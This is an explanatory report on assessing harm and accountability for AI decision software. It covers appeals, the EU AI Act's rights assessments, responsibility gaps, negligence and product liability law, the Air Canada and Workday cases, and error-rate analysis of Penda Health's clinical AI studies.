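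In the first workshop with this method, five participants considered an assistive robot and identified two hazards missing from typical lists, including that the robot could erode a person's confidence. Participants found the discussion after the guide words more useful than the words themselves. But the five had backgrounds in fields such as safety, ethics and architecture, and nobody checked the hazards they identified against later events. The workshop shows that the method can start a productive conversation, but provides little evidence on whether claimants would find hazards that experts miss. An agency could test this cheaply by running separate sessions with claimants and experts.

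People who live on benefits may fear that criticising the agency during a consultation will affect their claims, so an independent group should run the sessions. The agency should also pay participants for their time.

### Unusable appeals

Organisations often count the right to appeal as a barrier against harm. To estimate how well it works, a team needs to follow everyone who was wrongly refused, starting from the refusal. Suppose that of 1,000 such people, 900 open and understand the letter, 300 decide to appeal, 240 appeal before the deadline, and 216 win.

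The appeal has corrected only 216 of the 1,000 errors, even though 90 per cent of appellants succeed. A team that used the success rate in its fault tree would expect 100 wrongful refusals to remain, when there would be 784. The people who drop out are also unlikely to be a random sample. Someone who reads the language poorly, has dementia or works two jobs is more likely to miss the deadline, and may also be more likely to have a case that the software gets wrong.

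A successful appeal can also come too late. If a patient needs three more weeks in a nursing home and the appeal takes two months, she must either pay for the care herself or go home. The insurer may later reimburse her, but only if she could afford to stay.

The team should therefore record an appeal that people cannot use as a separate hazard in the hazard log. It could give sample letters to people resembling the claimants and ask them to write an appeal. If the participants cannot identify the disputed fact or the evidence they need, the agency should rewrite the letter before launch. The agency could also keep paying claimants until their appeals end, although it would lose some money on invalid claims. The person who hears the appeal must be able to consider new evidence, because reviewing the same file again may repeat the mistake.

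### Fundamental rights impact assessments

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will make some organisations answer questions of this kind. Under Article 27, they must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems, a class that includes software for deciding on public benefits. The assessment must describe:

- how the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often;
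- the categories of people and groups it is likely to affect;
- the specific harms that those people could suffer;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including its arrangements for complaints.

The questions differ from those in a medical risk file mainly because they start from privacy, equal treatment and access to a remedy as well as injury. They also apply to the organisation that uses the system, which can know more than the developer about its claimants, letters and appeals. If the Dutch tax authority had answered them honestly, it would have had to record that nationality affected whom it checked and that officials could not see the reasons for a score.

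An organisation that wants to use a system writes its own assessment, so it has a motive to find the risks acceptable. Article 27 requires it to send the results to a regulator, but not to wait for approval. The Act's preamble encourages organisations to involve representatives of affected groups, but the article does not require this. In similar cases, an organisation may rely on an earlier assessment or one by the developer. That saves work, but it could lead a town with many recent immigrants to reuse an assessment written for a town with few.

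The duty also has gaps. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A private employer that rejects applicants with hiring software generally need not carry out an assessment, although the Act classes such software as high-risk. The reference to insurance pricing also does not clearly cover a private insurer's software for refusing claims.

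It is also unclear how much such assessments help. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review of 77 organisational frameworks for governing AI in healthcare, which found that many had limited practical applicability. They conclude that there is little evidence that governance processes reduce harm to patients. Rights assessments could be more effective, particularly if regulators publish them and claimants can point to a promise that an agency has broken. But an assessment of the Dutch system would have achieved little if officials had recorded how severe the repayment rule was and then continued to apply it.

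## Who answers for a wrong decision

A rights assessment can list the people a system might harm without settling who must answer to them afterwards. An accountability gap arises when those people cannot fairly or effectively make anyone answer for the harm. When a professional makes a mistake, long-established rules decide who answers for it, and those rules do more than provide compensation.

### What accountability achieves

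Suppose a radiologist misses a tumour that most of her colleagues would have seen. The patient can claim compensation, and the hospital can ask her why she missed it. If she was careless, the medical regulator can restrict her licence. She and her colleagues can study the scan together, which makes them less likely to miss a similar one.

Now suppose software cleared the scan and no radiologist saw it. Compensation is the easiest of these functions to preserve, because a hospital or an insurer can pay whether or not anyone was at fault. An explanation is harder to get, because the developer can describe the training data and test results but may be unable to work out why the model cleared this scan. Only the people and firms behind the model can be disciplined. A regulator can fine the developer or withdraw the product, but a patient who wants somebody to admit a mistake may find that no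 individual made one.

If a model that never changes misses a tumour and the patient dies, it will keep missing similar tumours until somebody traces and corrects the fault. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, point out that clinicians often learn from incidents in which a patient was harmed. If they cannot understand how the software went wrong, they may learn only to stop using it.

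### Responsibility gaps

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) introduced the best-known version of the problem. He starts from the principle that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough knowledge and control to prevent it. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine usually meets this condition. But a machine that learns in use can change its behaviour in ways neither can predict, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible for everything it does. The machine cannot bear responsibility either. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

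His argument works best for a model that keeps learning from new patients. If the model is fixed, the developer can test it before release. The developer could therefore have predicted that it would miss about five tumours in every 100, even though nobody could have predicted that it would miss the one in this scan.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argue that Matthias's gap is really several:

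- a culpability gap, when a harm occurs but nobody deserves blame for it;
- a moral accountability gap, when the people involved cannot explain to others what they did and why;
- a public accountability gap, when officials cannot justify a decision to citizens;
- an active responsibility gap, when designers and users lack the awareness, ability or motivation to prevent future harm.

These gaps can occur separately. When Dutch tax officials could not see why a model had scored a parent as high-risk, there was a public accountability gap, even though many people were to blame for the repayment rule. Compensating the parent would not have closed that gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing the whole arrangement, including the institutions, so that it responds to the relevant human reasons and at least one person understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

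Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that people can extend to new technology. Sven Nyholm (2018) compares people who use automated systems to managers who delegate work. These users set the goals, watch the results and can stop or change the system, so he argues that they can be responsible for what it does.

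The disagreement depends partly on whether someone who accepts a known rate of error is responsible for each error that follows. Accepting that rate seems enough to make them owe compensation. A hospital that saves money by letting software read scans alone can fairly be expected to pay the patients whose tumours it misses. But if radiologists would have missed twice as many, the hospital may have done nothing wrong, just as a careful doctor sometimes makes a blameless mistake. It is therefore not always a problem if nobody is to blame. Even then, the patient deserves an explanation, and somebody has to look for what went wrong.

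### Blame for the nearest human

Organisations can also avoid an apparent gap in responsibility by blaming someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this to the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. Much of the blame fell on the operators who had misread the situation.

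A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 partly fits her account. One of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a woman crossing the road. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had not been watching the road, but not the company. The driver had failed to do her job and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Uber had given her the tedious task of watching a car that usually drove itself, and its software had failed to recognise the victim as a pedestrian.

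Lawton and colleagues make a similar argument about medicine, and call clinicians "liability sinks", after the heat sinks that draw heat away from electronic parts. Typically, software recommends a treatment, and the clinician accepts it or makes her own decision. She may not know which patients the training data lacked, but the final decision is legally hers. Lawton and colleagues argue that patients would sue her first because a claim against her needs less evidence than one against the developer, and her employer can afford to pay. The employer's liability still depends on a finding that she was at fault.

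Clinicians already expect to be held liable for decisions they make with AI. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes mock consultations about diabetes and childbirth, in which clinicians used simulated AI tools and actors played the patients. The clinicians agreed that they would be liable whatever happened. These are beliefs about the law, not court decisions, but they could still lead a clinician to switch the software off. *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* (Medical Economics, 2025) reports a similar warning from researchers in the United States, who want health systems to train physicians and give them feedback on when to trust AI.

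One remedy is to change what the software displays. It could predict a diabetic patient's blood test results under each treatment instead of recommending insulin, and leave the doctor and patient to discuss the choice. The doctor would then understand the decision and could reasonably answer for it. But a wrong prediction could mislead her as a wrong recommendation could, so somebody would still have to answer for defects in the software.

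### One wrong recommendation under negligence law

Medical Protection, a British organisation that supports doctors facing legal claims, describes a hypothetical case in *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026). A 69-year-old woman takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, for an irregular heartbeat. She has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting, which can strengthen warfarin's effect. Software wrongly recommends a higher dose, and her GP follows the recommendation. A week later she is in hospital with a bleed in her gut and needs surgery and intensive care. If the doctor instead worked in a hospital clinic in England, the hospital would also be involved.

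To win a negligence claim, the woman must show that someone who owed her a duty of care fell below the required standard and so caused her injury. Very few cases about AI have reached the courts. The most detailed guidance is a non-binding statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, issued in July 2026. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies that statement to medicine.

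The main test for the doctor, from the Bolam case of 1957, is whether a responsible body of doctors would have supported what she did. Under later case law, their opinion must also withstand logical analysis. If all responsible doctors would have insisted on another blood test before raising the dose, she was negligent, and the software's recommendation does not excuse her. If relying on the software was reasonable, the claim against her fails even though the recommendation was wrong.

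The woman must also prove that the higher dose probably caused her bleed. Suppose that 4 of every 100 such patients would bleed on the old dose and 10 would bleed on the higher one. The increase then causes about 6 of those 10 bleeds, which is enough to show that it probably caused hers. But if 6 in 100 would have bled anyway, the increase causes only 4 of the 10. The software would then have injured 4 people in every 100, and none of them could prove on these figures alone that the increase probably caused their bleed. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not ask instead whether an AI error contributed materially to the harm, which may help some patients.

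Suppose instead that the software correctly recommends a higher dose, but the doctor keeps the old one and the patient has a stroke. The Bolam test still applies, but the patient's lawyer can point to correct advice that the doctor ignored. The taskforce suggests that a radiologist could also be negligent for not using an effective cancer-detection system. Clyde & Co advises clinicians who use chatbots to record why they agreed with the output, and a doctor who disagrees with the software needs such a note at least as much.

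Medical Protection says doctors risk a claim whether they follow the software or reject it. The risk is narrower than that suggests, because a doctor is not liable merely for being wrong, but doctors lack a settled standard to follow. Phillips (2026) notes in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* that no body of case law yet applies negligence to medical AI, and suggests that guidance from professional bodies could help define what a reasonable doctor should do before accepting its advice.

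The hospital is liable for its doctor's negligence even if it made no mistake itself. It cannot be liable in this way for the software's conduct. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that such liability depends on a wrong by another person, and that the law does not treat AI as a person. But the hospital owes its patients a duty that it cannot delegate, so it is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective tool. It may also have been negligent itself if it bought the software without proper checks or failed to train the doctor.

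The developer could be negligent if it tested the software badly or exaggerated its accuracy. Proving this may require documents that only the developer has, as well as expensive experts. If the hospital pays the woman, it can ask the developer for a contribution, but the purchase contract may exclude this. According to Pinsent Masons, the taskforce thinks the developer is more likely to be liable the more a system can do without human input.

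The developer may have built the product on another company's language model. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports the taskforce's view that makers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* quotes the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, as warning that such chains can make it hard to determine who should be responsible.

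If the doctor, hospital and developer all acted reasonably, the woman may get no compensation. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, whoever suffers a loss in that situation usually bears it, unless someone promised a particular result.

### The proposal to treat software as a product

A patient injured by a wrong decision might have a stronger claim if the software was part of a physical machine. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, so a claimant need not prove carelessness. The Act probably does not cover software on its own, however. It may cover an X-ray machine with built-in AI, but probably not a chatbot that gives the same wrong answer and causes the same injury.

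Medical Protection wants the government to classify AI systems as products under this kind of regime. It argues that developers would have a stronger incentive to make safe tools, that doctors would be more willing to use them, and that the health service and doctors would pay less for defects in other people's products. It has an interest in the last of these because its members are doctors. Doctors could still be liable under its proposal. In its second hypothetical case, software and a radiologist both miss an abnormality on a chest X-ray, and Medical Protection says that the radiologist and the developer should both be liable.

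Strict liability would spare the woman from proving that the developer was careless, but she would still have to prove a defect. Suppose the software recommends a dangerous dose once in 2,000 decisions, and doctors working alone do so once in 500. Because the software makes this error a quarter as often, a court might decide that it provides all the safety people are entitled to expect. Her injury alone would not prove a defect. She would have a stronger case if the software often raised the dose after a patient vomited and doctors almost never did.

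Phillips argues for considering negligence before strict liability. Negligence is flexible, and a court can examine everyone's conduct and blame both a hospital that never monitored the software and a manufacturer that made untrue claims about it. A rule that put all the blame on the manufacturer might let the hospital off, and would be of little use to a patient if the manufacturer was abroad or insolvent. These are good reasons to keep negligence, but not to reject strict liability, because the 1987 Act leaves other claims available. Phillips also acknowledges that the flexibility of negligence makes its results hard to predict.

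The Law Commission provisionally favours reforming product liability law. Its consultation paper, summarised on its *Product liability* page, proposes treating AI systems as products however the supplier delivers them. It also proposes letting courts presume a defect in cases of exceptional difficulty, unless the producer proves otherwise. The consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and runs until 14 January 2027. The Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, and any legislation would come after that.

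### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has already adopted similar rules. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software in any form, including cloud services, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Products already on the market by then remain under the 1985 directive, so the two regimes will probably operate together for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

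If the warfarin software came under the new rules, the woman could ask a court to order the developer to disclose evidence once she had shown that her claim was plausible. The court could presume a defect if the developer failed to comply. It could also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult and she showed that the defect or link was likely. The developer could try to rebut these presumptions. It would remain liable for faulty updates, and for failing to supply necessary safety updates, while it controlled the software. It could not use a contract to exclude its liability to her.

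The directive needs national legislation to take effect, and some countries were late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026, five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had published no draft law, although the responsible department said it would meet the deadline. In late October, Germany had made significant progress while Spain was still at an early stage. Until a country passes its law, a patient there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, though she may have a claim against the state for the delay.

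The directive also does little for people who lose something other than their health or property. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that the directive now covers medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of some data. But being wrongly refused a benefit or job does not, by itself, entitle someone to compensation under the directive.

A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, could have helped with such losses by making it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, to link a defendant's fault to a system's output. But the Commission has withdrawn the proposal, as SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* notes, and the AI Act does not cover compensation claims between private parties. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI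 liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring AI liability rules back. Italy has gone ahead alone with a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against liability insurers, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*.

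### Air Canada's chatbot

A small Canadian case shows how an organisation may try to deny responsibility for its software. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the website stated that the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

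In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued in effect that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this, finding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. The tribunal also found that Moffatt, the customer, had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

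The ruling does not bind other courts, but according to Legal IT Insider, the UK taskforce also concludes that a business cannot avoid responsibility simply because a chatbot produced false information. The case was unusually easy to prove because Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, and the airline's own policy showed that it was wrong. A rejected job applicant usually has neither a screenshot nor a published rule to check the decision against.

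### *Mobley v. Workday*

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, an American company whose software helps employers manage staff and recruitment. He says that employers using its tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours. He and other applicants who later joined the lawsuit allege that the tools disadvantage people by race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies this and says that its tools consider only qualifications.

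The central question about accountability is whether a software supplier can be liable for its customers' decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed a lawsuit against Workday to proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of the selection of applicants to the company, which could make it their agent under anti-discrimination law. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those about unequal effects, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. In May 2025, she also provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

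On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to dissolve that group and to refuse permission for a class action that could cover millions of people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes a filing in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday also says that each employer configures the software differently and that nobody has shown that the tools assessed most of the applications, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). The applicants argue that the same screening technology operated across Workday's customers, as Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains. No court has decided whether the tools discriminate. In mid-November, the judge had not ruled on the request to dissolve the group, and a hearing on the class action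 is due in March 2027.

Workday's objection has some merit, because an employer that never switched on a tool cannot have used it to reject anyone. But applicants would find it much harder to bring separate claims. Mobley might have to sue more than 100 employers, most of which know less than Workday about how the tools rank people. Many applicants do not know that employers use AI, which experts give as one reason for the small number of such lawsuits, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*.

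### Accountability in a risk file

A risk file can help prevent such disputes if the team records, for each decision, who can explain it, stop it, correct it and pay for the harm. Matheson advises makers of medical products to settle similar questions for each safety-critical digital element, including who can change it and who reviews its performance. For the warfarin software, part of the record might look like this, with named people in place of the job titles:

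| Decision | Explain | Stop | Correct | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise one patient's dose | Clinic doctor | Clinic doctor, pharmacist | Clinic doctor | Hospital |
| Use the software in this clinic | Head of clinic | Medical director | Purchasing manager | Hospital |
| Release an update | Developer's safety manager | Developer's safety manager | Developer's engineers | Developer, up to its insurance limit |
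| Keep using it after a warning | Nobody named | Hospital's safety officer | Developer's engineers | Hospital or developer, in dispute |

The last row contains two accountability gaps, which the team should enter in the hazard log. The team can close the first by naming someone who must record why the clinic kept using the software. Closing the second requires a change to the contract.

Naming someone in the table helps only if that person has the power and information to do the job. In the first row, the doctor is responsible for explaining a dose, but she may have seen only the software's final recommendation. The team could test this by asking her to explain ten past recommendations within a day. If she can't, the developer should supply the missing information or share the task. A similar problem can arise under the EU AI Act's oversight duty if an organisation assigns someone to supervise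 a system but gives her no time to do it. When a clinician's name appears in nearly every column, the team should check whether it has created a liability sink.

The "pay" column needs an amount as well as a name. Suppose a faulty update causes 40 patients to bleed and each has a claim worth £200,000, for a total of £8 million. If the developer has £2 million of insurance and few other assets, £6 million remains unpaid unless the patients can also claim from their hospitals. Insurance also doesn't help fill the other three columns. For example, Doctronic reportedly holds malpractice cover in Utah, but that doesn't give a patient an explanation of why the system renewed her drug.

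People affected by a decision also need to know whom to ask about it. An employer that buys software to rank job applicants could agree with the supplier beforehand which of them will tell rejected applicants what the software did with their applications. The rejection letter could then include that contact. If neither is willing to explain, the employer has found an accountability gap before it harms any applicant.

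## Estimating the risk and deciding whether it is acceptable

A hospital that has settled who would pay for an injury still needs to know how many injuries to expect and how serious they are likely to be. Developers usually provide an error rate measured on a test set, which consists of cases not used to train the model. The hospital needs several other figures to estimate the risk from that rate.

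### From an error rate to a risk

An error does harm only if a person or the system acts on it and the action injures someone. The expected number of injuries is therefore:

decisions × chance of an error × chance that it leads to action × chance that the action causes harm

The hospital should calculate this separately for each kind of error. Suppose a prescribing system makes two kinds of error in 10,000 decisions:

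| | Hay fever dose too low | Blood thinner renewed after a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 200 | 5 |
| Patient receives the wrong prescription | 80% | 40% |
| Wrong prescription causes harm | 50% | 25% |
| Expected harms | 80 | 0.5 |
| Typical severity | A week of sneezing | Emergency surgery or death |

The system's error rate is 2.05 per cent. If the developer halved the number of hay fever errors, the rate would fall to 1.05 per cent and the system would look almost twice as accurate, but patients would still suffer one serious bleed in every 20,000 decisions.

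People are also more likely to act on some errors than others. A pharmacist may stop nearly every tenfold overdose but very few doses that are slightly too high for a patient with weak kidneys. A hospital can measure how often staff act on errors by planting some, as researchers did in the experiments on reliance. To estimate how often a wrong action causes harm, the hospital usually has to use medical research or track what happens to patients.

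### What 250 correct decisions show

Suppose a tester checks 250 decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance that all 250 decisions are correct is (1 − p)²⁵⁰, which is about 5 per cent when p is 1.2 per cent. The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 1.2 per cent.

When a test finds no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate. A developer who wants to claim fewer than one error in 10,000 decisions therefore needs about 30,000 test decisions with no errors.

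The calculation assumes that the cases are a random sample of those the system will meet, and that the tester recognises every error. In Utah, physicians approve renewals in advance only for the first 250 patients. If reviewers noticed 40 per cent of errors, the error rate could be 3 per cent even after 250 clean reviews. The upper limit on the error rate is also much higher for small groups. If ten of the 250 patients took a blood thinner, the error rate for such patients could be as high as 26 per cent.

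### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Few studies have followed errors from a system's output to the patient. Some of the best evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for about three years and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. The officers use AI Consult, software that sends their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displays its comments. In the first version, they had to press a button to get comments.

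In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which clinicians used this version. The reviewers found harmful advice in 115 (7.8 per cent) and considered 37 of these cases a major safety concern. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 reached the final notes, where clinicians adopted 25 fully and 42 partly. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured as a result.

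At these rates, 10,000 consultations would produce about 780 harmful recommendations, of which about 460 would reach the notes. It is reassuring that no injuries were found after 67 such recommendations reached the notes, but this is consistent with an injury rate of up to 4.4 per cent, or about 20 injuries in 10,000 consultations. The rate could be higher if the follow-up missed injuries.

The advice also prevented mistakes. The clinicians' first notes raised a safety concern in 547 of the consultations. According to the paper's detailed results, the advice removed the risk in 67 of these and reduced it in another 51, although the abstract describes the risk in all 118 as fully mitigated.

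Subtracting 67 harmful changes from 118 helpful ones suggests a net benefit, but it counts an unnecessary antibiotic the same as a missed emergency. The study also had no control group. Some clinicians might have corrected their notes without the software, and they may have consulted it mainly about difficult patients.

Agweyu and colleagues were worried that clinicians acted on 58 per cent of the harmful advice but only 22 per cent of the beneficial advice. Part of this difference may come from how the reviewers counted. The team re-examined the cases of major concern and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already chosen. A clinician could be counted as adopting such advice without changing anything, but she had to rewrite her plan to adopt a correction. The patient would still have received the wrong treatment without the software,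 so counting these cases as harm caused by AI exaggerates its effect.

### The trial of 9,691 patients

Only a comparison with similar patients treated without the software can show whether it changed patients' outcomes. Such comparisons are rare. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models. Of these, 1,048 used real patient data, and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

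In a 2025 trial at Penda's clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a second version of AI Consult. This version checks the notes automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days. A failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

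Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the software (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). But after the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the software. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial did not establish a difference in either direction.

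The adjustment probably reversed the result because the two groups were distributed differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the software group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585.

This can mislead. Suppose treatment normally fails for 4 per cent of patients at one clinic and 1 per cent at another, and the software cuts both rates by a quarter. If three-quarters of the software group attend the first clinic and three-quarters of the control group attend the second, the overall failure rate will be 2.4 per cent with the software and 1.75 per cent without it.

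The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. A large increase in short-term failures at these clinics is therefore unlikely, but the results provide little information about rare injuries. Fourteen patients in the software group died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the control group.

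Agweyu and colleagues call the software safe in their abstract, but in their discussion they acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and that they had not set a safety margin beforehand. A hospital should use the more cautious assessment in its risk file.

### Fewer errors in the notes

An earlier study at Penda gave a more favourable result. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the second version of the software in 39,849 visits. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had used it rated the notes of 5,666 visits. They found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors with the software. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers worked there.

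These findings are compatible with the trial because one study counted treatment errors and the trial counted treatment failures. The published figures imply that the raters saw a treatment error in about 57 per cent of visits without the software, whereas treatment failed for 2 per cent of patients in the trial's control group. Most of the errors must therefore have caused no failure that the trial could detect within two weeks.

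If the software prevented 13 per cent of treatment failures too, the failure rate would fall from 2.0 to about 1.75 per cent. A trial would need roughly 130,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting such a small drop. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, gave a similar figure of 139,000 for a meaningful difference, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

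The 2025 study may also have overestimated the improvement in care. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that unusually high baseline error rates and a non-standard measure of diagnostic error may have inflated the reductions in errors. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Software that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can also make their care look better than it was, because a reviewer who reads only the notes cannot tell whether a clinician didn't ask a question or just didn't record it.

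*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers wrote a plan for each patient and could revise it after reading a language model's advice. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged the plans from before and after the advice without knowing which was which.

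The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients and said the advice helped them provide better care in 95 per cent of cases. But the physicians saw little or no improvement. They found an error in 64 per cent of the original plans, and the advice reduced this by less than one percentage point, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

For 59 of the patients, academic physicians also used the written notes to review the plans. They found errors in 63 per cent of the original plans, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower in the revised ones. The physicians who had met these patients found a drop of only about four points, which was not statistically significant.

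The academic physicians were more highly trained and may have been right to value the extra treatment that the model recommended, particularly for high blood pressure. The laboratory results were less favourable to the model. After receiving its advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more negative tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they did not detect significantly more disease.

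The Nigerian study tested a different system, with health workers who had less training than Penda's clinical officers, so it does not show that AI Consult improved only the notes. Even so, given the study's results, a hospital should not estimate a reduction in injuries from better notes alone. It could instead have a second clinician examine a sample of patients, as Abaluck and colleagues did, which requires far fewer patients than a trial that measures rare injuries.

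### Device reports and recalls

A hospital might hope to estimate an injury rate from the reports that regulators collect of accidents with medical devices. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Sixteen per cent of the reports described actual harm, 9 per cent effects on the delivery of care, and 4 per cent near misses.

The 16 per cent figure is the share of reports that involved harm, not the share of patients who were harmed. To calculate the rate of injury, an analyst would need to know how many times the devices were used and how many injuries went unreported. Forty injuries would be a rate of one in 1,000 if the devices were used 40,000 times, but one in a million if they were used 40 million times. A missed tumour is especially likely to go unreported because it is easier to overlook than a broken scanner. Many reports also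 don't distinguish faults in the AI from hardware faults, data transfer faults or user error.

Recalls have similar limitations. In a separate study that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI-enabled devices authorised in the United States, or 4.8 per cent. This is not a patient's chance of encountering a dangerous device, because one recalled device may have served a million patients and another only a hundred, and a manufacturer can recall a device before it injures anyone. Some of the other 860 devices may have undiscovered faults, or may be too new for problems to have appeared.

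Reports and recalls are useful for finding hazards. A hospital that reads about a wrong dose after a software update can check whether its own system could make the same error. To estimate how often the error happens, the hospital should record every use of the system, the software version used, and any injuries.

### Tests of acceptability

ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to establish its own criteria for acceptable risk, and sets no limit itself. If a residual risk fails those criteria and reducing it further is not practicable, the manufacturer may weigh it against the medical benefits. People commonly propose three tests for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

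The test "no worse than a professional" is easy to explain, but the team has to decide which professional to compare the software with. A specialist may be the wrong comparison for patients who would otherwise see a clinical officer or nobody. The team must also decide in advance how much worse than the professional the software may be, because no finite trial can prove that two risks are exactly equal.

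The Kenyan trial shows why it matters when a team sets its limit. The results were consistent with odds of failure up to 8 per cent higher with the software. A team that had set a limit of 10 per cent beforehand could have concluded that the software was no worse, but not if its limit had been 5 per cent. Anyone who chooses a limit now already knows which conclusion it will lead to.

**A net reduction in harm.** This test subtracts the harm a system causes from the harm it prevents. It can justify a system that makes more mistakes than a professional if the mistakes are much less serious. It also requires a common scale for temporary illness, disability and death. Abaluck and colleagues used such a scale when they asked physicians how much healthy life a patient would lose under each plan.

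The health workers' original plans would have made patients lose an average of about 1,018 hours, or six weeks, of healthy life each. The revised plans were about 147 hours better, but the uncertainty was large, ranging from about 840 hours better to 545 hours worse. A few very harmful plans can account for most of an average like this, so a team that weights harms by severity often needs a larger sample than one that only counts errors.

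The **as low as reasonably practicable** test comes from British safety law. *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a mining accident, established that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A hospital would therefore have to spend £5,000 on a software change that prevented one serious injury a year, even if the system was already safer than the hospital's doctors, but it would probably not have to spend £2 million to prevent one mild rash.

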